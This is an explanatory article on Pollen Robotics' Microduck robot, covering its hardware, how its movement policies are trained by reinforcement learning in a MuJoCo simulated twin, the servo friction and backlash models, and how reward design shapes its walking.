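# Microduck: a small robot that learns new movements in a simulated twin

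## What Microduck is and where its learning takes place

Microduck is a small two-legged robot with the beak and waddle of a duck. Pollen Robotics, the robotics team of Hugging Face, presented it on 27 August 2026 and opened pre-orders the same day at an introductory price of $399 before taxes and shipping, with first deliveries planned before Christmas. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and acquired Pollen, a firm from Bordeaux in France, in 2025. The robot can walk, sit, crouch, kick a ball, pick up small objects, move on roller skates and get up after many kinds of fall. Pollen's engineers had a computer program find these movements by trial and error in a physics simulation of the robot, rather than writing them out joint by joint, and then copied the results to the real machine.

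Pollen Robotics' previous product, Reachy Mini, is a desktop robot that listens, speaks and gestures with its head. The company's launch post, *Meet Microduck*, describes Reachy Mini as a platform for AI that interacts and Microduck as a platform for AI that acts. A buyer can steer Microduck with a game controller without writing code, but Pollen pitches it mainly to people who want to train their own movements in simulation and see what happens when they try them on the real robot.

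### The hardware

The specifications in the table come from Pollen Robotics' *Press kit*.

| Part | Specification at launch |
|---|---|
| Size and weight | 25 cm tall, 14 cm wide, under 800 g |
| Motors | 15 |
| Motion sensors | Two inertial measurement units (IMUs), which measure rotation and acceleration: one in the body, one in the head |
| Camera | One, facing forward, with a light that shows when it is in use |
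| Depth sensor | A compact LiDAR, which times reflected light to measure distance, on a grid of 8 by 8 points |
| Gripper | An articulated beak |
| Sound | Microphones and a speaker |
| Short-range tag readers | Two NFC antennas, one in the head and one in the beak |
| Computer | Rockchip RK3566 chip with an AI accelerator, 1 GB of memory, 32 GB of storage |
| Wireless | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth |
| Battery | A removable 2,600 mAh camera battery, good for about an hour depending on use |

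Some of the less familiar parts are for play. According to Circuit Digest's *This MicroDuck Robot Based on an RK3566 Has No Arms*, bringing an object with an NFC tag close to the head or beak can trigger a particular move.

Pollen had not settled every specification by the launch. It asked journalists to treat as provisional the camera's resolution and field of view, the depth sensor's range, the radio versions, the programming languages supported by the software kit, and any age recommendation. The size, weight, motors and motion sensors were not on that list. A simulation of walking has to reproduce these, so a late change to the camera would matter much less for the trained movements than a change to a motor.

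### Why the makers wanted a small robot that falls

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the news site Axios that the team designed Microduck to be "made to move, ready to fall". He said this was partly to teach people that robots fail and make mistakes, which designers should take into account (Fried, 2026, *Hugging Face debuts Microduck, an adorable $399 waddling robot*).

Pollen Robotics gave more practical reasons. On a large humanoid, each bad attempt at a movement can be expensive, hard to reset, or too dangerous to run outside a laboratory. Microduck is very light, and a failed attempt usually just ends in a fall, so people can experiment at home, in a classroom or on an ordinary workbench. It can get up from many falls by itself, so they do not have to pick it up each time. The small size also keeps the price down and makes it practical to use several robots together.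 The team found Microduck far more fun in groups, for races or football, and a developer can study how several robots interact without needing a roomful of costly machines.

Microduck's program learns to move in a simulation, where it can fall a very large number of times without damage. The real robot falls later and far less often, and those falls show where the simulation was wrong. Its small body makes them affordable for someone without a laboratory.

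### Learning to sit down

Microduck ships with the ability to sit down, hold the pose and stand back up. A programmer could try to write this movement by hand, as a fixed timetable of angles for the hips, knees and ankles. The timetable might work on a level desk, but it would probably fail if the floor sloped or someone nudged the robot halfway down, because it doesn't adjust to what the body is doing.

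Reinforcement learning instead uses training by trial and error. The programmer starts with a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers, or weights. Roboticists call such a network a policy when it chooses what a robot does next. According to *Policies*, Hugging Face's technical note on the files that control Microduck, the policy receives an observation of 61 numbers at each step. These describe how the body is turning and tilting, what the joints are doing, and what command is in force. The policy returns an action of 14 numbers, one for each joint it controls. (The fifteenth motor presumably works the beak.) For sitting, the command includes a marker set to either sit or stand, so one policy handles both sitting down and standing up.

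In symbols, the policy is a function

*a* = π(*o*, *w*),

where *o* is the observation, *a* the action and *w* the weights. On the robot this calculation happens 50 times a second, or once every 20 milliseconds. Neither the camera nor the depth sensor contributes to *o*. In the roboticists' term Microduck's walking is blind: the policy reacts to a tilting body, and has no information about a step or a cable ahead. When the robot follows a laser dot, other software presumably turns the camera's image into a walking command.

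Before training, the weights are random, and the first attempts at sitting are twitches that end in a fall. Training improves them using a reward, a score that the programmer defines and the training program calculates at every step. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot gets one point for each step in which its trunk is both low and upright, and that an attempt lasts four seconds, or 200 steps. A simulated robot that lowers itself over one second and then stays put scores 150 points. One that drops in a fifth of a second, balances for 15 steps and rolls onto its back scores 15. One that stays standing scores nothing. The training program compares many such attempts, changes *w* so that the actions in the better ones become more likely, and then runs the next batch. It searches for the weights that give the highest average total, without anyone having to specify an angle for the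 knee.

The invented rule has a fault. A robot that drops in a fifth of a second and happens to stay upright would earn 190 points, more than the one that sits down gently, so training would push the policy towards slamming into the floor. The programmer would have to subtract points for hard impacts, and perhaps for jerky joints, then train again. Fixing faults like this takes up much of the work in this field. People who use reinforcement learning must define precisely what counts as a good movement, even though they don't have to describe how to perform it.

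All these attempts take place in the simulated twin, a computer model of Microduck's body, motors and surroundings. Pollen trains every policy in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that uses the state of the body and the commands to the motors to calculate where each part will be a moment later. Pollen Robotics' product page, *Microduck*, describes a single twin on which the company trained all the ducks, although press coverage has given the impression that each duck has its own. The twin models the robot's design, not the wear on an individual robot's gears.

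A simulated robot does not break, needs no battery and is not limited to real-world speed, and one computer can run many copies at once. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which describes a free toolkit for training robots in a version of the same simulator, reports that researchers can train policies in minutes on a single graphics processor. It also reports that policies transferred to real robots, including four-legged robots, humanoids and robotic hands, with no further training on the hardware. Microduck's makers applied an approach that researchers had already used on much more expensive machines.

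### From the twin to the robot and back

Pollen describes the work of adding or changing a skill as a cycle of four steps. For sitting, it would go roughly like this:

1. Train in simulation. The owner runs the training program on their own computer, or rents computing time through a Hugging Face service called Jobs, until the policy sits reliably in the twin.
2. Deploy on the robot. The owner saves the finished policy as a file and puts it on Microduck, whose software loads it.
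3. Refine the simulation. Perhaps the real robot sits down too fast and rocks backwards. The owner looks for the cause, finds for instance that the simulated knee was stronger than the real one, corrects the twin, trains again and deploys again.
4. Publish the policy, so that other owners can use it or build on it.

The third step exists because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the real robot. No model of a motor or a floor is exact, and trial and error can widen this gap because a policy may come to depend on details the model gets wrong. If the simulated feet grip slightly better than the real ones, for example, a policy can earn a high reward by relying on that extra grip, then slip on a real table.

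A success rate from the twin is therefore a prediction about the robot that somebody still has to check. One example is a walking policy for rough ground that a developer shared on Hugging Face. RemiFabre's *microduck rough walk g* reports that the policy fell in 12 of 110 simulated trials, against 32 of 110 for the standard walk. But nobody has run it on hardware, and RemiFabre adds that its transfer is less proven than that of a policy adapted from the shipped one. The fall counts also leave out power use. On flat ground, the policy draws 17 per cent more motor power in the simulation, so real motors would run warmer.

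At launch, the public evidence for the skills that come with the robot was mostly video. Pollen advertises a transfer from simulation to reality "that works", and its launch post includes a clip showing one learned behaviour side by side in the simulator and on the real robot. Fried describes sample videos in which Microduck picks up a dirty sock, skates, and recovers from falls and shoves. Such clips are good evidence that a policy can transfer to the real robot, but weak evidence of how often it does, since promotional videos need not include failed takes. Pollen is more careful elsewhere than in its headline, saying that the robot gets up from "many common" falls, which may not mean all of them.

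### Training a policy and running one

In the workflow that Pollen documents, a separate computer trains Microduck's policy, and the robot runs the finished result. Ghoshal (2026), in *Adorable waddling robot can pick up stuff and learn new tricks*, correctly reported for the technology site New Atlas that the owner trains a skill in a simulation on a desktop computer and then sends it to the robot. Popular Science gave a different account, saying that Microduck was conceived as a robot that "constantly learns from its mistakes" and so improves with use.

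In the formula above, training changes the weights *w*, while running the policy only calculates a new *a* for each new *o*. At 50 steps a second, Microduck can make this calculation about 180,000 times in an hour of battery life without changing the weights. The robot responds to a push within a fraction of a second because the push changes the observation. The policy learned this response in the twin, and it stays the same after the push, even if the robot is pushed again in the same way.

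The hardware suits this arrangement. Gear Live (2026) describes the Rockchip processor as a chip for budget Android boxes and says that training happens on the owner's machine, "not on the duck". Running a finished policy takes little computing. The policy files total about 6 MB, roughly the size of a few photographs, and the robot can use them without an internet connection. Training takes far more computing because it involves repeatedly simulating the body as well as adjusting the weights.

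The file on the robot also lacks what training would need. In its guide to Microduck's official policies, the electronics company Seeed Studio distinguishes a training checkpoint from the file for the robot. The checkpoint holds the policy, a second network that estimates how much reward lies ahead, the state of the procedure that adjusts the weights, and other records of the training run. The robot's file, in the standard ONNX format, holds only what is needed to turn observations into actions, and nobody can convert it back into a checkpoint to resume training. This is also a reason Pollen Robotics wants owners to share their simulated environments and training recipes along with their policies, since the file alone lets someone repeat a movement but gives them little help in improving it.

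The robot therefore gets a better skill by downloading it, without any practice. According to the developers' note on the policy files, a single update command turns a robot that can only stand into one that can walk.

Popular Science was partly right. Its article also describes the simulated twin and the transfer of skills from it, and over months a Microduck may well get better as a result of its mistakes. But the cycle stops at its second step unless a person watches the robot fail, works out why, and changes the twin or the reward.

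Some robots do keep learning in the real world. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) took skills that a four-legged robot already had and continued the reinforcement learning on the robot itself. It practised walking back and forth on grass and side-stepping on carpet, and got up by itself after failures. Such a robot has to work out its reward from real sensors, because there is no simulator to supply the exact position of its body. It also has to recover from falls without help, or someone must stand beside it while it trains. Microduck has a skill for recovering from falls, but it would still need a way to score its own attempts and a computer, on board or connected to it, that could update the weights.

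Pollen appears to have announced nothing of this kind between the launch and the start of October 2026. For now, a Microduck that trips on the edge of a rug will keep tripping there until someone trains a better policy and installs it.

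## How the simulated twin reproduces the robot's body and motors

A policy is fully trained before it runs on Microduck, so errors in the simulated body and motors carry over into the robot's movements. The body is easier to model than the motors because the designers already have drawings of its parts. Much of a small geared motor's behavior under load isn't in any drawing, and the manufacturer's data covers only some of it.

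### From design drawings to a simulated body

The developers export the robot's design drawings to MJCF, MuJoCo's text format for describing machines. The exported file describes a tree of rigid parts that starts at the trunk and branches into the legs and neck. Each part has a mass, a centre of mass and inertia values, which determine how hard it is to start the part turning. Each joint has a position, an axis and a range of movement. MuJoCo converts the file into a description that a program can edit, then compiles that description into the model it runs.

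Parts that touch something also need contact shapes. The simulator checks for collisions at every time step, so developers usually replace a curved outer shell with a few simple blocks and rounded cylinders. The soles matter most for walking, but in a fall the rest of the body also hits the floor.

The model can show where the feet are without simulating forces, because their position depends only on the joint angles. Seeed Studio's *Create a Custom Microduck Motion*, a tutorial for owners, uses this to design a front-to-back split. Its pose editor switches off gravity so the user can set each joint by hand. In the finished pose, the feet are level and about 9.5 cm apart.

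The masses need more care. Zakka (2026), in *From Simulation to Reality*, a doctoral thesis on open tools for training robots, tested how well a robot held still against gravity using a model's predictions. Calibrating the model on measurements from the real robot reduced the drift about a thousandfold compared with a model taken from the design files alone.

Bought-in parts make up much of Microduck's weight, which makes that weight easier to model. Its motors are Dynamixel XL330 servos from the Korean company ROBOTIS, each with a motor, gearbox, position sensor and controller in one small case. ROBOTIS's *XL330-M288-T* lists a weight of 18 g, so the fifteen servos account for about 270 g of a robot that weighs less than 800 g. Cables, screws and glue also add weight, but they are easier to leave out of a drawing.

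### Fourteen joints and a beak

The policy controls five joints in each leg and four in the neck and head.

| Part | Joints | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Left leg | Hip yaw, hip roll, hip pitch, knee, ankle | 5 |
| Right leg | The same five | 5 |
| Neck and head | Neck pitch, head pitch, head yaw, head roll | 4 |

Pitch is a forward or backward tilt, roll a sideways tilt, and yaw a turn to the left or right. Seeed Studio names the hip pitch, knee, ankle, neck pitch and head pitch joints in its example poses. The yaw and roll joints in the table are the ones that usually account for the rest of the joint count in a robot with this layout.

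In the split pose, each leg's hip pitch angle plus its ankle angle minus its knee angle equals zero to within a fifth of a degree. The ankle therefore cancels the forward tilt of the leg above it and keeps the sole flat. There is no second ankle joint to tilt the foot sideways, so the robot has to rely mostly on its hips to shift its weight from one leg to the other. This probably contributes to the waddle.

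The legs, neck and head use 14 of the 15 motors, which leaves one for the beak. Pollen Robotics does not state this directly, and its press kit mentions only "articulated legs, head and neck" beside the motor count. But the press kit also lists an articulated beak that grasps, and the launch post describes the beak closing on an object after the body has lowered, which requires a motor in the beak. The grabbing policy can therefore bring the beak down to a sock, but some other part of the robot's software must close it.

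### What MuJoCo computes at each step

The simulated trunk can move and turn freely, which takes six numbers to describe, and each of the 14 joints adds one more. MuJoCo advances all of them together in short steps of time:

1. It works out where every part is from the joint angles and finds the contact shapes that touch.
2. It adds up the motor torques, gravity and the effects of parts that are already moving. (Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres, or Nm.)
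3. It calculates the forces at the contacts, and at any joint that has reached the end of its range.
4. It calculates the accelerations, then uses them to update the speeds and positions.

In symbols, MuJoCo solves

*M*(*q*) *v̇* = *τ* − *c*(*q*, *v*) + *f*

for the accelerations *v̇*. Here *q* stands for the positions and joint angles, and *v* for their speeds. *M* is a table of inertias, which changes as the robot bends. *τ* is the motor torque, *c* covers gravity and the effects of motion, and *f* covers contacts and joint limits.

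The third step is the difficult one, because each contact force depends on all the others. A push on the left foot changes how hard the right foot presses on the floor. If contacts are perfectly rigid, no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. MuJoCo makes contacts slightly soft, which turns the calculation into a convex optimization problem, where a program can search downhill without getting stuck in a false minimum. The same calculation handles joint limits and dry friction inside the joints. The drawback is that a simulated foot can sink very slightly into the floor.

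Microduck's developers train in mjlab, a free framework for reinforcement learning built on MuJoCo. According to BAM's *mjlab (MuJoCo GPU)*, mjlab's default time step is 5 milliseconds. At that setting, the simulator takes four steps for each action of a policy that runs 50 times a second.

### Why an ideal servo is a poor model

The policy sends each servo a target angle, and the servo's own controller applies torque to move toward it. The simplest simulation treats the servo as a spring with a damper, with torque that grows with the distance to the target, shrinks with speed and stops at a fixed maximum. mjlab includes such a model, with three numbers to fill in. The example for hips and knees in its documentation has a torque limit of 100, which suits a much larger robot. ROBOTIS lists the maximum torque of an XL330-M288 at 5 volts as 0.52 Nm, measured with the shaft held still.

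Microduck uses a good part of this. Suppose that it stands on one leg and that the knee lies 3 cm to one side of the line along which its weight acts. The knee then has to supply about 0.24 Nm, nearly half the maximum. (The 3 cm is an assumption, and Pollen does not state which version of the XL330 it uses. The faster M077 version has less than half the torque.)

The gearbox adds two more problems, friction and inertia. In the M288, the motor turns 288.4 times for each turn of the joint, through plastic gears. Friction in the gears uses up some of the torque. The gearing also multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning core, or its resistance to changes in speed, by the square of the gear ratio, about 83,000, at the joint. Someone who pushes the leg has to spin up that core as well as move the leg.

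*Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* (Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues, 2024) notes that simple friction models are especially inaccurate when the controller is soft, as is common in reinforcement learning. A stiff controller raises the torque until the joint moves, whatever the friction, but with a soft controller, friction can determine where the joint stops.

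Their work is the basis of BAM (Better Actuator Models), a free software library that replaces the ideal servo in MuJoCo. Microduck's training code uses M6, the most detailed of BAM's six friction models, for the XL330. In its tutorial, Seeed Studio tells owners who write a new skill to check that BAM is still active.

### From a target angle to a torque

BAM begins with the servo's controller. Let Δ be the angle from the joint's present position to its target, in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). The controller converts this into a duty cycle *d*, the share of the time for which it connects the motor to the supply:

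*d* = *g P* Δ, limited to between −1 and 1.

*P* is a gain that the user can set, and *g* is a constant of the servo. The average voltage on the motor is *U* = *d V*, where *V* is the supply voltage. For the XL330, BAM lists 4,096 sensor counts per turn, a divisor of 256 for the gain and a full scale of 885, which together give *g* = 0.00288. At the factory gain of 400, the servo would act like a soft spring, applying its full voltage only when the joint is about 50 degrees from its target. Microduck's software may use a different gain.

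The voltage then produces the motor torque *T*:

*T* = *k* (*U* − *k ω*) / *R*.

*R* is the motor's electrical resistance, *ω* is the joint's speed in radians per second, and *k* is the torque constant, the torque produced per ampere of current. The term *k ω* is the back-EMF, the voltage that a turning motor generates in opposition to the supply. Because of it, less torque is available the faster the joint turns.

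ROBOTIS's figures allow a rough estimate of these constants. A stalled motor generates no voltage, so *R* is 5 volts divided by the stall current of 1.47 amperes, or 3.4 ohms. Dividing the stall torque by the same current gives a torque constant of 0.354 Nm per ampere, which is the value ROBOTIS prints. With that constant and no friction, the servo would reach 135 turns a minute with nothing attached, but ROBOTIS lists 103. A somewhat larger constant, about 0.4, fits both the stall torque and the top speed if friction takes 0.07 to 0.08 Nm in each case, which would be around a seventh of the servo's greatest torque.

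### The friction model

Engineers usually describe friction in a joint with two terms. Coulomb friction is a constant resistance that the motor has to overcome before the joint moves. Viscous friction grows with speed, as in a thick liquid. In its textbook form, this model gives no friction in a joint at rest, and the resistance abruptly changes direction when the joint reverses.

BAM avoids this by treating friction as a budget *B*, the largest torque that friction can supply at that moment. BAM's *Theoretical Framework* first calculates the torque *S* that would bring the joint to a complete stop by the end of the time step:

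*S* = −(*J ω* / *h* + *T* + *L*).

*L* is the torque from outside, such as the weight of the body on the knee. *J* is the inertia that the motor has to move, including that of its own core, and *h* is the length of the step. The friction torque *F* equals *S* if the budget is large enough, and otherwise as much of *S* as the budget allows. The joint then accelerates according to

*J ω̇* = *T* + *L* + *F*.

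Friction can therefore stop a joint, or keep it still, but it can never set one moving.

BAM's six models differ only in how they calculate *B*. The simplest, M1, has just the Coulomb and viscous terms. M6 is

*B* = *c*₀ + *c*₁|*ω*| + |*m*₁*T* − *e*₁*L*| + *r* (*c*₂ + |*m*₂*T* − *e*₂*L*| + *Q*),

where *r* = exp(−|*ω*/*ω*₀|^*α*).

The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the Coulomb and viscous friction. The factor *r* equals 1 when the joint is at rest and falls towards zero as it speeds up, at a rate that depends on *ω*₀ and *α*. Everything in the bracket after *r* is therefore extra friction that mostly affects a joint at rest or barely moving. Engineers call this the Stribeck effect. It is familiar from pushing a heavy box across a floor, which is hardest at the start. The constant *c*₂ sets the basic size of this extra friction.

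The terms with *T* and *L* describe load-dependent friction, which increases when the motor and the load press the sliding gear teeth together. M6 has separate constants for the motor's side (*m*₁ and *m*₂) and the load's side (*e*₁ and *e*₂) because a gearbox may be easier to turn from one end than from the other. The last term, *Q*, grows with the square of the torque. It equals *e*₃*L*² when the motor torque is larger than the load, and *m*₃*T*² otherwise. According to BAM's *Friction Models (M1-M6)*, this term is useful for servos that behave like harmonic drives, which are compact gearboxes with a flexible toothed ring.

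### One calculation for a knee

The example below uses the estimates *k* = 0.4 and *R* = 3.4, a 5-volt supply and the factory gain. The remaining values are assumptions: *c*₀ = 0.01, *c*₁ = 0.005, *c*₂ = 0.02, *m*₁ = 0.1, *m*₂ = 0.05, *e*₁ = *e*₂ = 0.02, *ω*₀ = 1, *α* = 1 and *J* = 0.002. The example also assumes no squared term. The body's weight exerts a torque of 0.1 Nm against the motor, and the time step is 5 milliseconds.

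| Quantity | Knee turning at 2 radians per second, 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from its target | Knee at rest, 0.2 radians (11 degrees) from its target |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage on the motor | 2.30 V | 1.15 V |
| Motor torque *T* | 0.177 Nm | 0.135 Nm |
| Load *L* | −0.100 Nm | −0.100 Nm |
| Torque needed to stop the joint | 0.877 Nm | 0.035 Nm |
| Friction budget *B* | 0.044 Nm | 0.054 Nm |
| Friction applied | 0.044 Nm | 0.035 Nm |
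| Torque left to accelerate the joint | 0.033 Nm | 0 |

Without back-EMF and friction, the moving knee would have 0.171 Nm left over, about five times as much. Training on that knee would produce a policy suited to a leg that straightens much faster than the real one does. Carefully tuning an ideal servo could correct part of the error, since back-EMF has the same mathematical form as a damper.

A joint modeled as a spring and damper could not reproduce the knee at rest, because it would keep moving until the spring balanced the load. In the real knee, the motor pushes harder than the load, but friction cancels the difference and holds the joint 11 degrees short of its target. To reach a given angle on the real robot, a policy has to command an angle beyond it, and it can learn to do so only if the simulated joint sticks as well.

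The supply voltage changes too. ROBOTIS lists the M288's torque and speed as 0.52 Nm and 103 turns a minute at 5 volts, but 0.42 Nm and 76 turns a minute at 3.7 volts. All the motors share the battery and cables, so a hard push with one leg can lower the voltage and slightly weaken the other leg. BAM can model this voltage loss as a resistor shared by all the motors. The battery supplies current only while the servo's switch is on, so the moving knee in the table, with 0.44 amperes in its motor, draws about 0.2 amperes from the supply. Ten such joints would draw 2 amperes, which would lower the voltage by 0.2 volts if the shared resistance were 0.1 ohms.

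BAM sets MuJoCo's joint friction to zero when it runs inside mjlab, so that friction isn't counted twice. BAM's friction formula depends on the load on each joint, but MuJoCo calculates that load too late for the formula to use, while it solves for all the forces. Duclusaud and colleagues therefore use the load from the previous step, which they consider accurate enough because the load rarely changes abruptly in MuJoCo's soft contacts.

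### Where the motor model comes from

Duclusaud and colleagues at the University of Bordeaux and the French research institute Inria measured friction with a pendulum. They fixed a rod with a weight at its end to a servo, had the servo move it, and recorded the angle. The servo swung the rod back and forth steadily faster, swung it slowly with small, quick swings added, raised the weight and lowered it slowly, or raised it and let go. They varied the weight, the length of the rod and the controller's gain, making about 100 six-second recordings for each servo.

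The team then ran the same movements in a simulated pendulum. In less than five minutes, an optimization program tried around 4,000 sets of values for the constants to bring the simulated angles as close as possible to the recorded ones. The team kept back a quarter of the recordings to test the result.

| Servo | Gearbox | Best friction model on the test recordings | Reduction in average error compared with M1 |
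|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamixel MX-64 | Ordinary gears | M5 | 2.93 times |
| Dynamixel MX-106 | Ordinary gears | M5 | 2.02 times |
| eRob80:50 | Harmonic drive | No clear gain beyond M3 | 1.51 times |
| eRob80:100 | Harmonic drive | M6 | 2.34 times |

M3 adds load-dependent friction to M1, M4 adds the Stribeck effect as well, and M5 is M6 without the squared term. In a second experiment, the team built two arms with two joints each and had them trace circles, squares and waves. On each arm, the best model again had less than half the error of M1. M4 was the best model on the arm with Dynamixel servos. M5 had done better than M4 on the pendulum but did not improve on it here, probably because its extra constants had fitted peculiarities of the pendulum recordings.

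The XL330 was not among the four servos tested. BAM's developers added it to the library later, and BAM's *Identified actuators* links to its constants and raw recordings. So the paper supports Microduck's method, but its error figures do not apply to Microduck's motors. Its results also give little reason to prefer M6 for a Dynamixel servo, since both Dynamixels tested had ordinary gears and the squared term did not make their models more accurate. The extra term may be harmless, because the fitting program can make its constants very small. A comparison of M4 and M6 on a moving Microduck leg would be useful.

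Anyone repeating the calculation for the knee should use the library's constants, not those in the sample file in BAM's instructions. That file is labelled "xl330", but its torque constant of 2.21 is about six times what ROBOTIS's figures imply. It is very close to the 2.19 that BAM's *MuJoCo (CPU)* uses in an example for the much larger MX-106.

Other robots have since used the library, including two mentioned in BAM's *Examples*: Microban, a 30 cm humanoid that learns to walk in mjlab, and SigmaBan, a humanoid that learns to stand up. These projects show that the model works in a full training program, but not how much it helps. Measuring that would require training the same skill once with M1 and once with M6, then counting the falls on real hardware. No such comparison appears to be public for Microduck or the XL330.

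The paper's model also leaves out some effects that a walking robot will meet. Its friction does not change with temperature, although motors warm up during play. It ignores sideways forces on the servo's shaft and how surfaces grip more firmly the longer they rest against each other. Training varies the model's constants at random, partly because constants fitted to one servo on a bench will not exactly match fifteen others.

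A neural network can instead learn the motor's behaviour from recordings. Duclusaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a network predicted a servo's torque from its recent position errors and speeds, and did better than a model of an ideal servo. They object that its developers never compared it with a well-fitted set of equations. Equations are also easier to correct, because if a simulated knee is too strong, an owner can check the voltage, the torque constant and the friction separately.

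### Loose gears

Gears need a small gap between their teeth, or they would jam. The gap lets a joint move slightly without the motor turning, which is called backlash. Microduck's twin allows one degree of backlash in each direction.

That is enough to affect balance. If the play in both ankles let the whole robot tip by one degree, the top of its head would move by more than 4 mm. Backlash also delays the motors. When a servo reverses, it has to cross the full two degrees before its gear teeth meet again, with a small knock, and push on the leg. At 2 radians per second, this takes about 17 milliseconds, almost the whole interval between two of the policy's actions.

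The twin reproduces each servo's free play by giving the servo a second hinge on the same axis as the first. BAM's torque drives the first hinge. The second has no motor and swings freely up to one degree either way. At that limit, MuJoCo treats it like any other joint at the end of its range. The motor's torque reaches the leg only at that limit. No friction formula could produce this effect, because friction resists movement and a joint inside its free play offers almost no resistance.

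The extra hinge creates a problem for the simulated position sensor. ROBOTIS describes the XL330's sensor as absolute over a full turn. It must therefore measure the output side of the gearbox, since the motor shaft passes through the same angle hundreds of times in one turn of the joint. The real sensor's reading follows the leg, including any movement due to play. At 4,096 counts per turn, one degree of play changes the reading by about 11 counts.

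In the twin, the angle of the leg is the sum of the two hinge angles, so the simulated sensor has to report that sum. If it reported only the powered hinge's angle, the leg could move through its free play without changing the reading, and the policy would train on joints that seem firmer than they are. The simulated servo's controller would also get the wrong input, since the real one sets how hard the motor pushes by comparing the sensor's reading with the target angle.

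The policy receives no measurement of the play, because the real robot has no sensor for it. Seeed Studio's tutorial tells owners to leave the unpowered hinges out of both the actions and the servo readings, so the number of actions stays at 14 even though the simulated body has many more hinges.

Other builders of small humanoids have used the same method. The rules of RoboCup (2021), an international robot football competition, let teams in its simulated humanoid league use hinges with backlash set to match real hardware. When Bit-Bots, a RoboCup team, trains its Wolfgang robot to walk, it adds to every motor an unpowered hinge with 0.035 radians (two degrees) of play.

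Seeed Studio advises owners to use the versions of the twin with backlash only in the last stage of training, along with pushes and changes in floor friction. By then the policy can already perform the movement with firm joints, and it has to learn to do the same with loose ones.

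## How reinforcement learning produces a walk

The twin calculates how the body moves when the servos receive a set of target angles. It doesn't specify which angles make the robot walk, so the training program has to find them. Pollen Robotics describes the standard walk as a velocity-tracking gait. The user chooses a speed and direction, for instance with the game controller's stick, and the policy is trained to match them.

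Many groups train legged robots on this task. *MuJoCo Playground* calls it a joystick environment and includes versions for several four-legged robots and five humanoids. One of the humanoids, the OP3, comes from the maker of Microduck's servos.

### The policy's inputs and outputs

Seeed Studio divides the observation's 61 numbers into 48 that describe the robot and 13 that specify the command. HannesVonEssen's notes on a running policy, *microduck-running*, divide the command into velocity, head and body.

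| Numbers | What they describe |
|---|---|
| 3 | How fast the body is rotating around each of its three axes |
| 3 | The direction of gravity, measured relative to the body |
| 42 | The joints: an angle, a speed and the previous action for each of the 14 |
| 3 | Commanded velocity: forward, sideways and turning |
| 4 | Commanded head pose, one number for each joint of the neck and head |
| 6 | Commanded body pose |

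Three numbers describe the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body, as an arrow of length 1. When the robot stands level, the arrow points straight down through the body and the numbers are 0, 0 and −1. If the robot tips forward by 10 degrees, they become 0.17, 0 and −0.98. They do not change when the robot turns left or right, so the policy has no measure of which way the robot is facing. It can match a commanded rate of turning, but small errors add up, and a robot that should walk straight may slowly curve off course.

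The list also omits the robot's speed across the floor. Microduck's motion sensors measure rotation and acceleration, neither of which gives speed directly, so the policy has to rely on what the joints are doing. Larger robots often have more information. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), for example, gave the four-legged ANYmal its own speed as an input when training it to walk over stairs and slopes. In the twin, the reward can still use Microduck's exact speed, because the simulator calculates it.

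Each of the 14 actions is an offset from a standing pose that the developers call HOME:

target angle = HOME angle + action.

The angles are in radians, so an action of 0.1 for the knee moves its target about 6 degrees away from the standing position. The servo then pulls towards the target, subject to the friction and delay that the actuator model reproduces. An action of 14 zeros sets the target to the standing pose. This gives training a better starting point than random angles, since a network whose outputs are close to zero keeps the robot near that pose, though it wobbles.

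The policy makes 50 of these decisions a second, or about 17 per step if a step takes a third of a second. The walking policy receives no clock signal and no sequence of footsteps to follow. Each action moves the legs, which changes the next observation and therefore the next action. When training has gone well, this loop settles into a walk.

The network is small. The example settings in mjlab's *Training with RSL-RL* use three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, though they are for the Unitree G1, a humanoid much larger than Microduck. With 61 inputs and 14 outputs, such a network has about 198,000 weights and takes up 0.8 MB. Seven policies of that size would total about 5.5 MB. The seven that Pollen ships total 6 MB, so Microduck probably uses similar layers.

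### Scoring a walk

The reward for walking is a weighted sum of terms, and the developer chooses the weights. According to mjlab's *Rewards*, the program also multiplies each term by the duration of the step, here 0.02 seconds. The weights can then be read as points per second, and the total does not change just because the policy makes decisions more often.

For following the command, Rudin and colleagues used a formula that many later projects share:

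score = exp(−*e*² / 0.25),

where *e* is the difference between the commanded and the actual speed in metres per second. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls smoothly towards zero as the error grows. They used the same formula for the turning rate, at half the weight.

Other terms cover balance and smoothness. mjlab's tilt term adds the squares of the first two gravity numbers, so it equals zero when the robot is upright. Another term adds the squared changes between one action and the next. Developers usually give these terms negative weights, which penalizes tilting and jerky commands.

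The table gives the scores for two moments in which a simulated Microduck has been told to walk straight ahead at 0.4 metres per second. In the first, the robot walks at 0.35 metres per second. Its body turns at 0.3 radians per second as it waddles and leans by 5 degrees, and each of its 14 actions has changed by 0.1 radians since the last step. In the second, the robot stands still and upright. The weights of −1 are assumptions.

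| Term | Formula with weight | Walking | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | exp(−*e*² / 0.25) | 0.990 | 0.527 |
| Turning rate | 0.5 × exp(−*e*² / 0.25) | 0.349 | 0.500 |
| Tilt | −1 × (squared gravity numbers) | −0.008 | 0 |
| Change in action | −1 × (squared changes) | −0.140 | 0 |
| Points per second | | 1.191 | 1.027 |

A robot that ignores the command and stands still earns 86 per cent as much reward as one that obeys. It loses some of the score for forward speed, but loses no points for swaying or changing its actions. mjlab also offers a bonus of one point per second for not having fallen, which would raise the figure to 93 per cent.

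Early in training, the comparison is even worse for walking because a fall ends the attempt and any further reward. Over 20 seconds, a robot that stands still collects about 20 points, while one that walks well for 3 seconds and then falls collects fewer than 4. Training can therefore settle on standing still, which scores well under the reward the developer wrote.

The main problem in this example is the divisor, 0.25. An error of 0.4 metres per second is modest for a robot the size of ANYmal, but it equals Microduck's normal walking speed, so Microduck can make an error that large by standing still. Dividing by 0.04 instead cuts the standing robot's score for forward speed to 0.018, while the walking robot still scores 0.939. The totals become 0.518 for standing and 1.141 for walking, so walking now earns a clearly higher score.

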